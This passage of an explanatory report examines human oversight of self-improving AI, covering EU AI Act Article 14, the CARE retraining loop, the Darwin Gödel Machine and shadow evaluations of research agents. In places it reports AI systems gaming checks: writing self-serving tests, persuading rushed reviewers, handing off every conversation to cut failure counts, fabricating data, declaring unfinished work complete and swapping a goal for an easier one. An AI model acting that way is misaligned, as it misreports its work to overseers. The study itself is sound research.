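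People can make such mistakes less likely by choosing cases in which the possible goals lead to different decisions. The engineer could add Maria and Marco Rossi to the tests, along with one customer whose first name the company has recorded in two very different ways. If the agent handles both cases correctly, she can rule out the three-letter rule, but other rules could still agree with hers on every case she has tried.

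Letting the agent score itself makes this worse when it also writes its own tests. If it has adopted the three-letter rule, it may write only tests that the rule passes. A person therefore has to supply some of the cases, or check the agent's labels against facts about the customers. She, or someone with the authority to do so, must also approve changes to the goal. The company can guarantee that it will follow this procedure, but not that the agent's future behaviour will match the approved goal.

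Human approvals can teach a system the wrong goal if developers use them in later training. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and the system learns to produce more of them. These summaries make it easier to approve work without examining it, and the next round of training rewards the system for those approvals as well. This is a hypothesis about deployed agents, although it fits the evidence that training on raters' approval can make answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. To break the loop, a company could exclude routine approvals from training and use only decisions that someone has checked against independent evidence.

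### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in employment, law enforcement and biometrics. The company's duplicate-removal function would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that ranked its job applicants could.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand.

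The duties for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, because amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects based solely on automated processing of personal data. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision. Article 22 may therefore apply even when a bank employee formally makes the final choice.

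Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than the wording of Article 22. A trained overseer who steps in only when necessary may prevent serious harm, while someone who signs every decision without thinking provides no real oversight. Chiodo and colleagues want people to be more involved. They argue that oversight can hardly be "effective" or "meaningful" if the person sees only a finished result, and that the law should favour systems that give the person real questions to answer along the way.

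Baum and Laux's approach is easier to carry out for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, because a recruiter cannot have a long exchange with the system about every applicant's score. But Chiodo and colleagues' approach is practical for the scoring rule, which changes less often. Before ranking anyone, the system could prompt the recruiter to say whether a gap in employment should count against an applicant, and why.

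Article 14 does not clearly require that conversation. Developers must build in the means of oversight before the system goes into use, but the oversight itself applies while the system is in use. The article does not require a person to check each reward, label or self-generated score during training. Chiodo and colleagues make a similar criticism, saying that both European laws focus on human involvement at a very late stage.

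The boundary is less clear for a system that keeps learning after its release. Baum and Laux classify a periodic review that leads to retraining as oversight while the developer operates the system, so on their account a human overseer could influence later training signals. Their classification is not a court ruling. A recruitment system could give its overseer every power that Article 14 lists, including the power to reject any ranking, without anyone having checked what training on its own score had led it to favor in applicants.

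## Who judges when AI systems do AI research

AI systems now help to build other AI systems. They write code, run experiments and propose changes to training, so a wrong verdict on one system can carry over into its successor. Chen and colleagues sort the 1,250 papers in their survey by what the system improves:

| What the system improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | 393 |
| Its policy, through training | 340 |
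| Its evaluator | 318 |
| The research process itself | 139 |
| None of these (theory, limits and safety) | 60 |

Nearly all the papers study systems with a human on the loop, in which scoring is automatic and people audit the outcomes. Closed loops are rare in every category.

The situation may be less reassuring than the survey suggests, because the survey includes AI companies' internal work only if they publish it, and their systems are probably the most advanced. The searches also favoured recent and active topics, and only one person checked the classification.

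Chen and colleagues find that a system's gains tend to depend on what judges it. Systems scored by proof checkers have the strongest results, followed by those scored by tests, then by learned judges, and finally by their own confidence. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. In one study they describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. Without outside feedback, the amount that changed from round to round fell by 55%, but it rose again after a single outside check in the third round.

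### CARE: an outside model makes the diagnosis

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system that repeatedly retrains a customer-service model for Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan. The model doesn't do research, but each version supplies the experience from which the next one learns. Keeta wanted a cheaper model of its own to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It first trained an open model with 31 billion parameters on past conversations, then improved it in rounds:

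1. The current model serves some customers while GPT-5.4 serves the rest.
2. An outside frontier model searches the current model's conversations for failures. A separate reviewer challenges each finding, and the instructions for both leave out which model wrote the conversation and how anyone had rated it.
3. The outside model decides whether the fault lay with the customer-service model, its written instructions or a tool. People repair faulty instructions and tools.
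4. If the model was at fault, the outside model finds the first wrong decision and writes the smallest correction that the information available at that moment would justify. An independent verifier checks the correction.
5. The customer-service model makes the decision again. Training moves its token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of itself that can see the diagnosis and the correction.
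6. The new version takes a simulated test. If it scores at least as well as the current version, it serves real customers alongside GPT-5.4, and a person then decides whether to promote it.

The second step prevents the system from learning the wrong lesson from an unhappy customer. In one conversation, a frustrated customer wanted a refund, but the model never told him the refund's status and showed him an order from the wrong merchant. The reviewer rejected the first analysis and, after a second, concluded that the model had behaved correctly. The system had not yet identified the order, so the company's rules allowed the model only to ask the customer which order he meant.

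Jiang and colleagues use an outside model to diagnose failures because a model that diagnosed its own "would reinforce its own errors". They would consider letting the model propose its own corrections, but would still leave inspection and verification to others. This is a sound precaution, although two models can make the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how often the outside model agrees with human annotators or correctly identifies the cause of a failure.

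The simulated test has 559 cases, which a program compiles from the company's current rules. Its score is

S = ½[A + (100 − B)]

where A is the percentage of cases that the model completes correctly and B is the percentage of its simulated conversations with a confirmed failure. The last column below compares the share of customers who gave four or five stars with the share for GPT-5.4 over the same period.

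| Version | A | B | S | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 93.00 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| After round 1 | 93.12 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| After round 2 | 94.58 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| After round 3 | 95.30 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| After round 4 | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| After round 5 | 94.10 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The score rose in every round, but customers rated the model further below GPT-5.4 after the first round. Few customers left ratings in the early periods, so that drop may be chance. Chance could also explain the small leads in the last two rows. The final model had fewer than half as many confirmed failures as GPT-5.4, which had a rate of 4.60%, yet the ratings don't show that customers preferred it. One possible reason is that the same inspection procedure found the failures used in training and counted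 the failures in the test. The two sets of conversations were separate, but the model may still have learned to avoid the kinds of failures this procedure detects.

A failed experiment shows why the score has two parts. Jiang and colleagues trained another version to prefer each correction over the original mistake, without using the frozen copy. This version learned to hand conversations to human staff at the first turn. Its failure rate was 1.88% because it made few decisions, but it completed 15.1% of cases. A gate that counted only failures would have ranked it above the version that Keeta promoted. Its score on the two measures combined was 56.61.

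People at Keeta set the standard by writing the rules and deciding how much each measure counts. The outside model and the simulator apply it, and a person approves the result. That person had five updates to approve between late July and mid-October, which left time to examine each one.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) requires human approval for fewer changes. The system may make its own rules stricter without asking, but a person must approve any change that loosens them. It cannot edit the machinery that judges its proposals. In Soni's own tests, a small model improved from 20% to 70% accuracy, and the gate rejected a candidate that had only become more confident. The arrangement saves reviewers' time, but a stricter system is not always better, as with the customer-service model that was so cautious it handed everyone to human staff and was almost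 useless.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: benchmarks select the next version

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) relies more on automatic scores to decide what to accept, using test results where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that it chooses which self-modifying agents to keep in its branching archive by their scores on two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, while some parts of the search process stay fixed.

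People set this standard when they wrote the benchmarks and designed the search. The system applies it by running the benchmarks' tests and using a selection rule to choose which agents to keep. This is easier to automate than Keeta's procedure because a program can run tests on code, but there is no equivalent test for a whole conversation with a customer. However, the agents can improve only in ways the benchmarks measure, and faulty tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified could lead the system to keep the wrong agents.

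The archive limits the damage from such a mistake. If a later test shows that one line of agents has gone wrong, developers can return to another branch, which they could not do if each new agent had overwritten the last. But someone still has to devise that test, and until then, small losses that the benchmarks miss can build up over many updates.

Some newer systems also change the evaluator. Chen and colleagues describe a successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the criteria evolve along with the agents. They count at least five projects in 2026 that improve the judge together with the system it judges. The aim is to stop agents from exploiting a fixed test, but a judge that changes with the agents may also share their mistakes. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question which effect will be stronger.

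### A system that stopped trusting its own score

A-Evolve-Training, another system in the survey, comes closest to training a successor without people. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, started the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no human involved. On a public leaderboard, it scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

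Partway through, the system's internal score reached record highs while its external results did not improve. The system then changed its search policy and treated a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. Chen and colleagues regard this as the first practical sign that a system can stop being misled by a corrupted measure of its own progress.

The episode is encouraging, but A-Evolve-Training could detect the problem only because it had an outside result to compare with its internal score. It applied the standard and accepted the results by itself, but people had chosen the objective and the range of changes it could make.

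AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests programs, has found faster ways to multiply matrices on Google's hardware, better schedules for the company's data centres and simpler circuits for its AI chips. These discoveries speed up the development of later AI systems. An automatic evaluator can score each candidate program, for example by measuring how fast it runs, so AlphaEvolve doesn't have to judge whether its work is interesting.

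### What the developers report

AI companies rely on a mixture of judges for their own evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports progress on CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. The published results supply the right answers. Reproducing a paper is useful preparation for research, but the original authors have already chosen the question and the method.

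According to Chen and colleagues, the essay also says that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code as of May 2026, while people still chose which problems mattered. The company merges only code it has accepted, so this figure depends partly on how strictly it checks that code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint. If reviewers approved changes more quickly to keep up, the company could merge more of Claude's code without the code getting better.

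The essay also cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a language model judged whether those sessions succeeded. Part of the rise could therefore come from work that is more convincing to the judge but no better.

OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. This claim is harder to check. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document describing GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and safety tests does not mention this work. The estimate of time saved also gives little information about who checked the results or how many of the model's proposals the researchers rejected.

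### When the original researchers do the judging

To better judge open-ended research, Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and had the paper's authors review what the agent produced. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer matches the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use for each paper, and access to processors for experiments. It could also send its drafts to other AI reviewers.

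The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. People had to fix one fault in the software around the model, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found some minor results interesting and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents soon gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data, failed, and argued that the data contained no signal of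 the changes, which the paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

The agents also handled criticism badly. An AI reviewer working from the finished document never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the authors later made. But it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

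The agents' work in this experiment was not good enough, but they were mostly honest about it. Kirgis and colleagues examined the records and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent evidence, so the failure was not reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the results didn't support them. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught it before the final draft.

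Other tests have found less honest behaviour. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the right response was to admit that a task could not be done. Seven models failed to act honestly 34.2% of the time, and all seven made up data when the real data was missing, though some disclosed it. This is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found, because the benchmark was designed to create pressure to finish an impossible task, while Kirgis and colleagues had instructed the main agent to check its subordinates' work.

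### What two rejections can show

The authors' reviews of these projects show that a project can pass every technical check and still use the wrong evidence. Counting completed experiments would have made the projects look successful, because the agents ran hundreds. An automatic score for better code or faster training would also have missed the problem, because the difficult decisions were about which data to use and when to start again.

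Two papers provide much less evidence about how often agents fail. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had exactly that chance, both would still be rejected 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. It would take 29 independent failures in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate was below 10%. The low scores and the similar mistakes in both projects make the result more informative than these calculations suggest, but it still doesn't give a reliable failure rate.

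The reviewers were not neutral either, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's designers are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They disclose this and have released the reviews so that others can disagree, but the agent's paper and full records for one project remain private.

Blind review would remove some of these biases, but expert judgement is noisy even where it is the best standard available. NeurIPS has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Developers can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

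The failures may also be partly due to the model or the software around it. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-change project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same problems, although this agent found a real dataset to work with. It used its whole budget in just over two days, while the first two agents used less than half of theirs. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

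### Could an AI reviewer replace the experts?

If an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its scores to train better research agents. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer agreed with the experts in rejecting both papers, but a program that rejected every paper would have agreed with them too. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they cannot establish the reviewer's accuracy without papers that deserved to pass.

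Two projects in the survey suggest that AI reviewers still rate research too highly. One tested twelve leading models on 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had scored for soundness, and the models were consistently too optimistic. In the other, automated reviewers that saw only the finished papers rated the best agent's work as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, another AI conference. Reviews that also examined the code and data, and a further check by people, showed that this rating was too high.

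A more accurate reviewer might not stay accurate when used to train a research agent. The agent could learn what makes a paper look sound, much as Kenton and colleagues' mathematics model learned to influence its judge. Developers would therefore still need experts to check the agent's latest papers.

Judging a proposed project is also only part of choosing what to study. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from deciding which questions to consider and from noticing that a question no longer deserves an answer. A system that judged proposals perfectly could still spend years producing excellent answers to a question that had stopped mattering. Chen and colleagues call this frame lock-in and warn that the system's own measurements won't reveal it, because they all rest on the assumption that the question is worth answering.

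The project on changed data raises a related problem. The researchers wanted a way to detect the change, but after its early failures the agent set out to show that no such way existed. That can be a legitimate discovery if the evidence is strong, and the agent had little alternative, since its instructions required a paper and did not allow it to give up. But it had replaced the researchers' goal with one it could reach. The researchers noticed because they had set the question themselves and read the result closely.
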